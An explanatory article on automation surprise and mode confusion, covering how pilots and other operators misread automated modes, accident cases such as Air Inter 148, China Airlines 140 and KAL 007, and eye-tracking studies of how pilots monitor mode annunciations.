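# Automation surprises and mode confusion: how operators misread automated systems, and when it ends in severe failure

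## Autopilot modes and the words used for misreading them

Automation surprise and mode confusion are names for trouble that people have with machines that behave in more than one way. A mode is a setting or state that determines how a system responds to inputs and events. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined the trouble most closely in airline cockpits, though it also occurs with word processors, cars and household gadgets. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a remote control that runs a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder, depending on which of four buttons the user pressed last. Somebody watching a tape gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens, because the remote is still in video recorder mode and mute is a television command. The remote has no display and its buttons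 do not stay down, so the user has to remember which mode it is in.

An airliner's automatic flight system has many more modes than that. It can change modes without a command from the pilots, and it keeps flying the aircraft while they work out what it is doing. According to *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, a guidance circular from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, crews mostly manage this well and automation has contributed substantially to airline safety. Accidents in which a crew misread the automation are rare, and much of what researchers know about them comes from the far more common misreadings that ended harmlessly.

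### Steering by keyboard, knob and button

The flight management system (FMS) is the computer system that plans a flight and can steer the aircraft along the programmed path. Sarter and Woods (1993) describe its controls in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of papers written for NASA. Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for typing in the route and the altitudes and speeds to meet along it. The pilots share a mode control panel, which has knobs for setting a target airspeed, heading, altitude or vertical speed, and buttons that activate the modes. A number set on the panel has no effect until the pilot activates a mode that uses it.

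Pilots find out which modes are in force by reading the mode annunciation, a line of short text on each pilot's main display. SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, explains that on current aircraft this line usually runs across the top of the screen and covers vertical modes, lateral modes and thrust. The text distinguishes active modes, which are controlling the aircraft now, from armed modes, which take over once some condition is met. Garmin's *Vertical Navigation Modes (VNAV)*, a manual for avionics simpler than an airliner's, describes a typical example. During a programmed descent, the system arms an altitude-capture mode, which takes over near the target altitude without anyone pressing anything.

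Before a descent from cruise, the FMS calculates a top-of-descent point, where the aircraft must leave its cruising altitude to stay on the programmed path. If the crew has activated vertical navigation mode (VNAV), the aircraft should start down at that point on its own. The crew can instead dial a lower altitude into the mode control panel and choose a simpler mode such as level change or vertical speed. *Automatic Flight*, another SKYbrary entry, calls the first way of flying strategic and the second tactical. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods of changing altitude. Pilots tend to fly tactically when air traffic control changes the plan, and they then have to keep track of two sets of targets, one in the keyboard unit and one on the panel.

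A Boeing 737-300 pilot who answered a survey by Sarter and Woods described a descent that went wrong in this way. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at flight level 290, about 29,000 feet, instead of the planned 310. The crew complied but left 310 in the keyboard unit as the cruise altitude. The autopilot, the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust) and VNAV were all on, and the display showed the top-of-descent point, but the aircraft stayed level when it got there. By the time the pilots had traced the cause to the old entry, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent, and the flight management computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path. That caused an alert at air traffic control, and the speed rose to the maximum limit. This is one pilot's recollection, which the researchers shortened, but it is a good example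 because nothing had broken and no step was unusual.

Airlines train pilots to avoid misreading the mode by checking the annunciation after every selection. SKYbrary stresses that pressing the button is not enough, but the check is easy to skip. In a NASA bulletin of incident reports, a pilot lists other modes that would have worked for a descent and admits not following the company's rule to check the annunciation after each input.

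### From word processors to supervisory control

The idea that modes cause errors came from offices and laboratories. Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, studied slips, meaning actions that the person did not intend. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he reviewed roughly 1,000 incidents and named one group "mode errors", after the text editors of the day, which had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. Norman attributed the error to the user's misclassification of the situation, since both the intention and the typing were correct.

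On that reading, a mode error does not need a machine with modes. Norman's examples include a person who picked up a ringing telephone and bellowed "Come in", though he allowed that other mechanisms might explain that one. Later writers narrowed the idea. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats a mode error as a joint breakdown of user and machine, in which a person loses track of the machine's configuration and the same input has different effects in different configurations. This definition excludes the telephone example and makes the designer partly responsible, since somebody chose to give the same input two meanings.

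Larry Tesler, a programmer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had been working on the designer's share of the problem since the early 1970s. In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, he recalls an editor called NLS in which the user gave the command before naming the text it applied to. The software had to wait in a mode for the rest, and outside text entry almost every keystroke or click changed the mode. Tesler and his colleague Tim Mott reversed the order in an editor called Gypsy, finished in 1975. The user selected the text first and the command then ran at once, which removed most of the modes. In a 1981 comparison that Tesler cites, experienced Gypsy users did a set of standard tasks in two-thirds of the time that NLS users needed, although Gypsy offered fewer functions than the other editors in the test. Tesler still accepted some modes, for example in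 graphics programs, where choosing a brush puts the user in a painting mode, as long as the current mode is shown where the user is almost certain to be looking.

Tesler's 1981 definition of a mode gives it "no role other than to place an interpretation on operator input". This suits an editor, which does nothing until somebody types, but not VNAV, which can move an aircraft without new input. A pilot flying through the FMS exercises supervisory control, setting goals and watching while the automatic system controls the aircraft from moment to moment. Sarter and Woods argued that the older concept of mode error was inadequate for this kind of work. A user who is wrong about the mode of a simple device does no harm until he or she acts, but a pilot who is wrong about the FMS mode can do harm by failing to act. This is because an FMS can run through a long sequence of maneuvers after a single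 instruction, and it can change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or comes near a protection limit, a boundary built in to keep it out of an unsafe state.

The questions users ask also changed. Tesler often heard "How do I get out of this mode?", which users ask when they know there is a mode. Earl Wiener, who surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s, found them asking "What is it doing now?", why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a question that a pilot asks after learning of a mode from its consequences, and it became the title of their 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*

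### Four terms, and cases where they separate

The vocabulary that grew out of this work is loose. Andre and Degani call "automation surprises" an ill-defined phrase and report that people use it for more or less any problem that follows from losing track of modes. The terms are more useful with narrower meanings:

- Mode error: an action that would be right in one mode, taken while the system is in another.
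- Mode confusion: a false belief about which mode is active or what that mode will do, whether or not the operator ever notices.
- Mode awareness: knowing the active mode, what it is doing and what it will do next.
- Automation surprise: the moment an operator notices that the system is not behaving as expected.

Mode awareness is now the established official term. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), covers it in an appendix to its current guidance to airlines on managing the flight path. Anticipating the next mode is the part that matters most in practice, because a pilot who can predict a mode change knows when to look for it.

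Mode confusion, mode error and automation surprise occurred one after another in an incident that happened to Asaf Degani in his own car. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. The rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the gas pedal and held 60. Over the next ten miles or so he forgot that the cruise control was still on, and the car had no indicator to show it. This was the mode confusion, and it had no effect while he kept pressing the pedal. At his exit he took his foot off the pedal, meaning to coast down the ramp and slow for a turn. This was the mode error, since lifting the foot is the right way to slow down only if the cruise control is off. The surprise came when the car had slowed to just under 40 and the cruise control took over with a jolt. He lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which was empty.

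Confusion can also occur without surprise. In a simulator experiment by Sarter and Woods, 65% of the pilots who had to abandon a takeoff did not know that the autothrottle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. A pilot who made this mistake could stop the aircraft safely and never learn of it. The late descent on the 737 involved both confusion and surprise but, strictly, no mode error. The pilots were in the mode they wanted and took no action that belonged to a different one, but they were wrong about what VNAV would do with an out-of-date cruise altitude.

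An automation surprise can also happen when nobody has misread a mode. Partial system failures were a separate category among the surprises that pilots reported to Sarter and Woods. If a faulty sensor feeds the wrong altitude to an autopilot that is holding altitude, the aircraft climbs or descends unexpectedly, even though the crew chose the right mode, knows which one is active and understands how it works. Their false belief is about the data the autopilot is using. In practice, a sensor fault can also cause mode confusion, because losing an input often changes what a mode does. When the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, failed during the same simulator experiment, about half of the pilots did not know what this meant for the FMS.

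These distinctions affect what a study can count. Asking pilots about their surprises finds only the confusions that were noticed, so it must understate how often crews are wrong about modes. Stopping a simulator at random and questioning the pilot can also find unnoticed confusions, but Sarter and Woods object that the question itself hints at what matters and may prompt pilots to recall knowledge they would not otherwise have used. They preferred to include events in the simulated flight that a pilot with good mode awareness would visibly respond to. They acknowledge that this method assumes awareness shows in performance, but a pilot may do the right thing out of habit. Interviews after the flight only partly solve this problem.

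### When surprises are most likely

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how an automation surprise develops. A mode error, or an indirect mode change that the operator did not directly command, can open a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set up to do. The gap then persists, sometimes for minutes. Crews generally discover it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have leveled off, rather than by reading the mode displays. By then they may have little time left to recover.

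According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions combine: the automated system acts without an immediately preceding command from the operator, feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak, and the operator's mental model, the understanding used to predict how the system will behave, has gaps. They based this on surveys, simulator studies, incident reports and accident investigations. No single experiment varied the conditions one at a time, so this is a judgment about a pattern, but it fits the individual cases closely. On the 737, VNAV was supposed to begin the descent by itself, so the pilots took no action at that moment whose result they would naturally check. The indications they relied on looked right, and they had not connected the cruise altitude in the keyboard unit with the start of the descent.

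Andre and Degani's analysis of the cruise control suggests that training cannot solve the whole problem by closing the gaps in the mental model. They mapped every state of the system and found that its switches look the same when it is merely on as when it is holding a stored speed and waiting to resume it. A driver who understood the device perfectly but did not remember the last few steps could not have told which state it was in, or what the car would do when he lifted his foot. Clear feedback is also of limited use to someone who does not know what the displayed mode will do. The next three sections therefore treat the conditions separately, covering first mode-dependent commands and uncommanded mode changes, then the displays, then what operators know.

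## Commands that depend on the mode, and mode changes nobody commanded

The effect of a pilot's input depends on the automation's current mode, which can change between one input and the next. Investigators have traced three airline disasters to a mismatch between the crew's actions and the active mode. Near Strasbourg in 1992, an entry that was right for one autopilot mode was far too large for the mode in use. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot accidentally triggered a mode and then pushed against it with the controls. Over the North Pacific in 1983, the mode that should have steered an airliner along its route never took over. In all three cases, the investigators knew more about what the automation did than about what the crew believed.

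### Two meanings of "33"

On the evening of January 20, 1992, Air Inter 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, was descending toward Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. It hit a mountain 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft began its final descent at the correct distance from the airport but descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

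An A320 pilot can set the autopilot to descend at a rate in feet per minute (vertical speed mode) or at an angle in degrees (flight path angle mode). The same knob sets the number in both modes, and the same window displays it. On the accident aircraft, the window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so a rate of 3,300 appeared as "33", while an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3". Letters a third the size of the digits indicated the mode. The button for switching modes was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob.

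The approach chart gave a slope of 5.5 percent, and the captain had converted this correctly to 3.3 degrees while briefing the co-pilot. What that angle means in feet per minute depends on how fast the aircraft is moving over the ground:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(path angle)

An aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees with a ground speed of 145 knots loses roughly 850 feet per minute. (The investigators' figure of 800 corresponds to a ground speed a little under 140 knots.) In vertical speed mode, the same two digits command a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, almost four times too fast. In angle mode, one click of the knob changes the path by a tenth of a degree, or about 26 feet per minute at 145 knots, while in vertical speed mode it changes the rate by 100 feet per minute.

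Switching to angle mode was an extra step the crew had to remember. The A320 pairs vertical speed with heading mode, which holds a compass direction, and flight path angle with track mode, which holds a direction over the ground. The controller was giving the crew headings to fly, which suited heading mode. Air Inter's procedure was to change to track and angle before the turn toward the runway, but the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission of investigation thought the captain might have put this off to make the controller's instructions easier to follow. The turn then brought the aircraft in too tightly, and the crew had to correct the line, extend the flaps and landing gear and start down, all within about a minute. Both pilots were new to the A320, the captain with 162 hours on it and the co-pilot with 61.

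None of the recorders stored which mode was active, so the investigators worked it out from the aircraft's movements. Changing the pair of modes during a turn, or as a descent begins, makes the control surfaces jerk slightly. The recording showed no such jerk between the start of the last turn and the crash, so the crew had not switched modes in that time. The investigators then simulated the descent in both modes. In angle mode, even the maximum setting of 9.9 degrees produced only about 3,050 feet per minute. The point at which the autopilot began to ease the aircraft toward its target rate also fitted vertical speed mode much better. They concluded that vertical speed mode was almost certainly active.

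They were far less sure why the captain had asked for that rate, and wrote that they could not establish the reason "with any degree of certainty". They kept three explanations:

- The captain believed he was in angle mode. He had forgotten to switch, or he had pressed the wrong button, since an identical one for showing altitude in meters sat right next to the knob.
- The captain knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialed "33" mechanically, because that was the number he had announced in his briefing.
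- The panel failed, either because the mode button did not work or because the autopilot received a different value from the one on display.

The commission called both the mistaken mode and the number from memory "quite probable" and did not choose between them. It considered a panel fault very improbable but could not exclude it. Investigators knew of one panel that had corrupted a selected value, in three incidents on a single aircraft eight months after the crash, which came to about one such defect per million flying hours. The commission estimated that crews failed to notice a mode mix-up for some time about once per 100,000 hours, and it warned that incident reporting tends to understate such figures. The captain also seems to have set the number deliberately, because the descent rate had the same two digits as the angle he had briefed. A fault or a careless spin of the knob could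 have produced almost any rate.

Some later accounts drop this uncertainty. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, an entry in an online accident database, states as fact that the crew did not notice which mode they were in. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* notes that nobody conclusively established the mix-up. Under either of the leading explanations, the captain made a mode error, because "33" was the right entry for angle mode. But it was mode confusion only if he had the wrong mode in mind. If he knew the mode and dialed the number from memory, a clearer mode indication would have helped him little, though a window that showed "3300" in full might have helped.

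The commission argued that the layout of the panel made such errors more likely, but it could not show that the layout caused the error on this flight. To start a descent, a pilot sets the number and activates it with the same knob, in one continuous movement. The pilot must first choose the mode with a different control elsewhere, and people under time pressure tend to skip preliminary steps that do not themselves produce the result they want.

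The wrong entry also took some time to have a visibly wrong effect. The autopilot limits how sharply it lowers the nose, so in these conditions requests for 1,050 and 6,000 feet per minute would have begun with the same movement. The only difference was that the acceleration lasted about forty seconds instead of a dozen or so. The aircraft dropped below the published path 26 seconds after the descent began and hit the mountain 32 seconds later. Almost everything the pilots said in that minute concerned lining up with the approach. The captain noticed the high speed and extended the airbrakes, but did not react to the descent rate that was causing it.

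The investigators found at least two very similar incidents, in different countries, in which crews had made the same mistake and survived. Neither Airbus nor the certification authorities had known of them. Both aircraft had a ground proximity warning system, which alerted the crew that they were dangerously close to terrain. Air Inter had chosen not to install the system on its A320s. At least one other airline had already told its pilots not to use angle mode, because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

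### Pushing against go-around mode

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of China Airlines 140 was hand-flying an Airbus A300 on a normal approach to Nagoya, Japan, in good visibility. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, a control on the thrust levers that pilots use to abandon a landing. This activated go-around mode, which increases thrust and commands a climb. The crew knew the aircraft was in this mode, but it still caused them trouble.

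The events that followed took 100 seconds. The times and angles below come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission. The stabilizer is the horizontal part of the tail, and a more negative angle pushes the nose up harder.

| Seconds after the go lever | Event | Stabilizer angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust rises and the aircraft starts to level off above its approach path | −5.3° |
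| 7 | The captain tells the first officer to disengage the mode | −5.3° |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage, in go-around mode | −5.3° |
| About 31 | The stabilizer is close to its nose-up limit | −12.3° |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots | −12.3° |
| 52 | A stall protection function adds thrust | −12.3° |
| 58 | The captain takes over the controls | −12.3° |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | −12.3° |
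| 75 | The nose is 40 degrees up and speed is down to 115 knots | −10.9° |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground beside the runway | |

In the first half-minute, the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to get back down to the approach path. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer, in the nose-down direction. The autopilots were in go-around mode and were commanding a climb. Because his push prevented them from raising the nose with the elevators, they moved the whole stabilizer in the nose-up direction. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* likewise describes the stabilizer's movement as compensation for the pilot's input.

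For a while the elevators and the stabilizer nearly canceled each other out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, more or less as the first officer wanted, although he had to push unusually hard. The stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevators, so each degree it moved had much more effect than a degree of elevator. By the time the stabilizer reached −12.3 degrees, the elevators could barely hold the nose down, and the speed was falling.

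Disconnecting the autopilots stopped them from trimming any further, but the stabilizer stayed where they had moved it. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Then the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed 11.5 degrees, and a protection against stalling automatically raised thrust. On this aircraft more thrust also pushes the nose up, so the protection added to the motion the pilots were trying to stop. The captain took over, reduced thrust, found that he could not stop the nose from rising, and decided to go around after all. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled and fell. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

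Nobody knows who engaged the autopilots, or why. Neither pilot announced it. The Japanese investigators thought the captain might have done it without telling the first officer, or that the first officer might have hit the switch while pushing the wheel. The engagement matters because until then the first officer was only pushing against extra thrust, and the stabilizer was in its normal position.

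The captain, on the other hand, knew about go-around mode. He pointed out the go lever five seconds after the first officer triggered it, and twice more in the next 35 seconds he told the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode. His difficulty was getting out of it. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, a crew on this aircraft had to select both a different lateral mode and a different vertical mode, and pressing the button for land mode did nothing. The investigators inferred that one of the pilots had pressed only that button. The recorder showed no autopilot disconnection, which a proper change would have produced, and 53 seconds after the go lever was triggered the captain asked, apparently puzzled, whether the aircraft was in land mode.

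The effect of the first officer's push on the wheel depended on the autopilot's mode. While the A300 autopilot is capturing the radio beams that lead to the runway, a pilot can help it by applying force to the wheel. In go-around mode, the autopilot responds to the same force by moving the stabilizer against the pilot. The investigators thought the crew might have learned from the first situation that they could override the autopilot in any phase of an approach. They also suggested that the captain might have carried the belief over from the Boeing 747s he used to fly. The A300 manual cautioned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode, but the investigators found those passages hard for pilots to understand. They also found that the aircraft did not adequately alert the crew that the stabilizer was moving.

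FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport*, a trade press account of the findings, lists deficiencies in the design of the flight control computers alongside pilot error and poor training. That division of blame seems fair. The crew made basic coordination mistakes, and the captain took over late. But a pilot can hardly signal his intentions more clearly than by pushing hard on the wheel, and the autopilots kept trimming against him.

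The captain had only the first of the three parts of mode awareness as defined here. He could name the active mode but did not know what it was doing to the stabilizer or what it would do next if the first officer kept pushing.

### A mode that never took over

Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747, left Anchorage for Seoul on August 31, 1983. Its planned route over the North Pacific avoided Soviet territory, but soon after takeoff the aircraft began to drift north. It flew over the Kamchatka peninsula and, more than five hours into the flight, over the island of Sakhalin, where a Soviet fighter shot it down. All 269 people on board died.

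The 747 had inertial navigation, which calculates the aircraft's position by measuring its movements from a known starting point. The crew programs the route as a series of waypoints. With the autopilot's selector in the heading position, the autopilot holds a compass direction. With it in the inertial navigation position, the autopilot steers along the programmed route, but only after it has captured that route. To capture it, the aircraft must be within 7.5 nautical miles of the programmed track and flying toward it. Until then the mode is only armed, and the autopilot keeps holding its heading.

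Because of this condition, the same turn of the selector can work at one moment and have no effect a few minutes later. Suppose an aircraft starts on the programmed track but flies a heading that diverges from it by 3 degrees. At 480 knots, it will be 7.5 miles off the track after about 18 minutes, or 143 nautical miles. The crew can capture the track if they select inertial navigation before then and turn toward it, but if they select it later, the mode will arm but won't engage unless they steer back. This example is hypothetical, but Korean Air Lines 007 was already about 12 miles north of its route when it passed Bethel, the last navigation beacon on the Alaskan coast.

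ICAO investigated the loss twice. In 1983 it had no flight recorders and relied on radar data and simulations. It found two explanations plausible. The crew might have flown a constant heading without realizing it, or they might have entered the aircraft's starting position at the gate with a 10-degree error in longitude, so that the navigation system followed a route in the wrong place. ICAO reopened the case after Russia handed over the recorders. The recordings showed that the autopilot had held a magnetic heading of 245 degrees from a few minutes after takeoff until the attack. This ruled out the second explanation, because an aircraft following a misplaced route would have changed heading.

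In its 1993 report, ICAO concluded that the crew had either left the selector in heading or moved it to inertial navigation when the aircraft was already too far from the track to capture it, and that they had not noticed. It could not say which, because the recordings showed the heading but not the sequence of selections behind it. The crew's state of mind also had to be inferred, because the cockpit voice recorder kept only about the last half hour, long after any decision about the selector. The pilots' position reports to air traffic control were consistent with the crew thinking they were on their route, and ICAO found no sign that they knew otherwise.

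If the selector stayed in heading, the crew forgot a step. If they moved it too late, they followed the procedure and were wrong only in thinking it had worked. In both cases they had to notice that something had not happened. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission described the same difficulty in the case of Air Inter 148. A pilot who presses the wrong button, or a button that does not work, can find out only by noticing that the expected change is missing from the display, and the commission thought this depended on the habit of checking every change that does occur. When a heading at first runs close to the planned route, nothing about the flight itself prompts the crew to check again. There is no evidence that the crew of Korean Air Lines 007 ever experienced an automation surprise about their navigation, and their confusion appears to have lasted for the whole flight.

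### Modes that change on their own

Each of the disasters above involved a control that the crew used or failed to use. Modes also change without any pilot input, or as a side effect of an input made for another purpose. These indirect mode changes are a normal part of automatic flight, and most are useful. They have different triggers, which affect how easily a pilot can anticipate them.

The most familiar trigger for a mode change nobody commanded is nearing a target, such as a set altitude. Eight and a half minutes before Air Inter 148 crashed, it was descending at 4,800 feet per minute toward 5,000 feet, the altitude it was cleared to. As it got near, the autopilot changed to altitude capture mode and began to level off. The crew had set that altitude, so they had good reason to expect the change. Capture can still surprise pilots who make an adjustment while it is under way, because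 the adjustment may cancel it. An MD-88 flew through its cleared altitude after an adjustment of this kind.

Protection limits work differently, since the pilot does not set them and rarely gets near them. In vertical speed mode, an A320 keeps to the selected rate even if its speed increases. If the speed goes too far above the maximum for the current flap setting, the autopilot abandons the selected rate and reverts to open descent or open climb, depending on the altitude selected on the panel. In open descent, the engines idle and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. With the flaps where they were on Air Inter 148, the limit was 200 knots and the autopilot would have changed mode at 204. The aircraft was flying at 192 knots when the captain extended the airbrakes. A mode change might have drawn the crew's attention to the descent, or they might have missed that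 too. The limit protects the flaps and does not depend on the aircraft's height above the ground.

Other mode changes happen when a sensor reading reaches a value that the designers chose in advance. During an automatic landing, the autopilot raises the nose and the autothrottle closes the throttles at set heights above the ground, as measured by the radio altimeter. The pilot can predict these changes as long as the altimeter is right, but a false reading can trigger them at the wrong height. This happened on Turkish Airlines 1951, when the autothrottle reduced thrust for landing while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up.

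These categories overlap, since every indirect change depends on a sensor, including altitude capture, but it is useful to distinguish them by where the threshold comes from. Pilots choose their own target altitudes and can remember them, but they have to know from training that the flap limit has a margin of 4 knots or that the throttles close at a certain height. Even that knowledge is not enough when a sensor is faulty.

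The remaining trigger is the coupling between the autopilot and the autothrottle. An aircraft can control its speed with thrust or by pitching its nose up and down, and the two systems have to divide the work. If the autopilot is using pitch to follow a path or hold an altitude, the autothrottle has to control speed. If the engines are at idle, only pitch can control speed. So when one system changes mode, the other often has to change as well. This also happened on Air Inter 148. In the same second that the autopilot began to capture 5,000 feet, the autothrottle went into the mode that holds a target speed. Nobody had to command the change, and in this case it was harmless.

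The consequences are worse when a mode change leaves no system using thrust to control speed and the crew assumes that one is. A different interaction between the two systems left Asiana 214's thrust at idle on its approach to San Francisco in 2013.

### Why these changes are hard to follow

In their 1995 paper on how pilots get into unexpected modes, Sarter and Woods discuss an accident that combines several of these triggers. In February 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore with its engines at idle. It was in open descent, a mode the crew did not want so close to the ground. Sarter and Woods list three ways a pilot could activate open descent on that aircraft: selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, pulling the speed knob while the aircraft was in a mode for climbing or descending quickly, or simply selecting a lower altitude while the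 autopilot was in altitude capture.

The last of these is an indirect change, and Sarter and Woods thought it a likely explanation of what happened. The crew may not have realized they were within about 200 feet of their earlier target altitude, close enough for capture to begin. They would then have had no reason to think that dialing a new altitude would do more than change a number, or to look for a mode change. By the time they understood the situation, about ten seconds before impact, the engines could not recover from idle fast enough. As with Air Inter 148, the crew's beliefs are a reconstruction and could be wrong in detail, but how the mode logic worked is not in doubt.

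Sarter and Woods point out that early research on mode errors concerned devices that change only when a user tells them to. Andre and Degani's remote control is one example, and a user who remembered every button press would always know its mode. The mode of an A320 also depends on the aircraft's position, its speed and which mode it was in when the input arrived, so a pilot could remember every input and still be wrong about the mode. In the Bangalore case, the same turn of the altitude knob would not have changed the mode if the aircraft had been 1,000 feet above its old target.

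A second pilot makes the mode harder to track, because an entry by either pilot can change it while the other is flying. The Japanese investigators thought the first officer at Nagoya might not have known that the captain had engaged the autopilots. If so, he was pushing against a system he believed was off. Crews can guard against this by announcing every selection aloud, but the pilots at Nagoya did not do so when the autopilots engaged, and the Air Inter crew had also skipped many of their airline's required calls.

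Sarter and Woods also stress the problem of timing. A simple device gives feedback right after the input, while the user is still paying attention. An armed mode may engage minutes after the pilot selected it, when the pilot is talking to air traffic control or setting up the next part of the approach. Pilots cannot watch the annunciations continuously, so they check them when they expect a change. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it works well for targets they set themselves, but it works badly for a protection limit they have never reached, a side effect they do not know about, or a mode that should have engaged and did not.

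Sarter and Woods did not measure how much each of these factors adds to the rate of mode errors. They argue from how the systems work, and support the argument with accidents and with simulator studies in which experienced pilots missed mode changes or failed to predict them. Their central step is still hard to dispute, because if a mode can change without a command, a pilot cannot know the mode just from knowing their own commands. Pilots have to predict the change from an understanding of the system, or read it from the annunciation before it shows in the aircraft's behavior.

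## Mode displays that are shown but not taken in

Pilots often miss a mode change even though the annunciation normally shows the new mode as soon as it takes effect. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, cites a simulator experiment from 1995 in which researchers made the autopilot change its vertical mode without a command. The annunciation worked normally each time, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

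The same thing happens on ordinary flights. In December 2007 a Boeing 737-700 was climbing and turning to an assigned heading when it flew through the wake of another aircraft. The jolt switched the autopilot from the mode that turns to a selected heading to control wheel steering, which does not. Both pilots' main displays showed the new mode throughout, but the captain reported that neither pilot noticed the change until air traffic control gave them a correction, by which time they were about 70 degrees off course.

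### Small text, away from the button

Pilots select a mode on the mode control panel but have to look at a different display to see whether the selection worked. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research into mode awareness, lists this separation among the causes of poor monitoring.

The active mode appears on the display as a word or an abbreviation, and a typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral steering and vertical steering. The labels can be very similar. On the Boeing 747-400, two versions of vertical navigation mode appear as VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT. The aircraft starts down by itself at the top-of-descent point in VNAV PTH but stays level in VNAV ALT.

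On Boeing aircraft, a green box surrounds new mode text for ten seconds to draw the pilot's attention. FAA guidance to manufacturers suggests boxing or flashing the text for about ten seconds when an armed mode engages. But the box makes no sound and disappears by the time a pilot has finished a short radio exchange.

Pilots also find other instruments more useful than the annunciations. In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, Sarter (2024) concludes that pilots tend to monitor what the aircraft is doing, such as its speed and altitude, in preference to the annunciations. In one of the experiments she covers, Huettig and colleagues (1999) tracked the eyes of pilots flying an Airbus A340 simulator and found that the pilots spent 4.7 percent of their looking time on the annunciations.

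This habit is reasonable because a wrong speed or altitude can endanger the aircraft, but a mode change may not affect either for some time. An aircraft cruising in VNAV ALT has the same speed and altitude as one cruising in VNAV PTH until the point where it should begin its descent.

Pilots sometimes watch the annunciations closely. Dill and Young (2015) had ten airline crews fly a variety of approaches in a NASA simulator. The pilot flying looked at the annunciations about every 9.5 seconds and the monitoring pilot about every 4 seconds. Modes change often during approaches, and crews expect them to. Some scenarios also included failures and bad data. Low averages over a whole flight may therefore hide periods of close attention.

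### Twenty 747 pilots on a flight to Los Angeles

The most detailed evidence comes from a joint project of NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois, whose results Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published in 2007. Sarter has since reviewed those results in her FAA report, as have Mumaw, Billman and Feary in a 2020 NASA report, *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*.

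Twenty 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a full cockpit simulator. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. They used real airline checklists and procedures, and a controller changed their runway, altitudes and route. The pilot who was not flying acted partly as an experimenter, so the study measured how individual pilots monitor rather than how crews do.

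The pilots spent 31 percent of the time looking at the primary flight display, which shows the mode annunciations along with speed, altitude and attitude, and 25 percent looking at the navigation display. They spent only 2.5 percent on the annunciations, or about a minute and a half in an hour. Their glances at the annunciations averaged 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

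The researchers then checked whether pilots looked at the annunciation within 20 seconds of each mode change. Pilots did not look in time for:

- 34 percent of the changes they had commanded themselves
- 31 percent of the changes that the automation made and that they could expect
- 40 percent of the changes that the automation made and that were less expected

Surprisingly, pilots who had just pressed a button were no more likely to look at the mode display than pilots whose aircraft had made a predictable change on its own. Pilots looked somewhat less often after unexpected changes, as the timing of their checks would suggest. Even when pilots had every reason to expect a change, they failed to look about a third of the time.

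Three times during each flight, the researchers replaced a displayed mode with one that made no sense at that point and left it there for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the first false mode and ten looked at each of the others, so pilots looked in 31 of 60 cases. A pilot said the mode was wrong only once.

The false text did not affect how the aircraft flew, so the result is less serious than it sounds. A pilot who checked the text against the speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong. But the test shows that the annunciation gives little protection when it is the only sign of trouble.

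Another event in the same flight did affect the aircraft. Air traffic control changed the cruise altitude, and when the pilot entered the new one, the automation switched to VNAV ALT. In that mode, the aircraft would not descend at the top-of-descent point unless the pilot took an extra step to restore VNAV PTH. Only four of the 20 pilots did so in time. Nine others looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation during the cruise but did not act on it. The remaining seven either never looked at it or had their eye-tracking data lost. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

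### Where "30 to 40 percent" comes from

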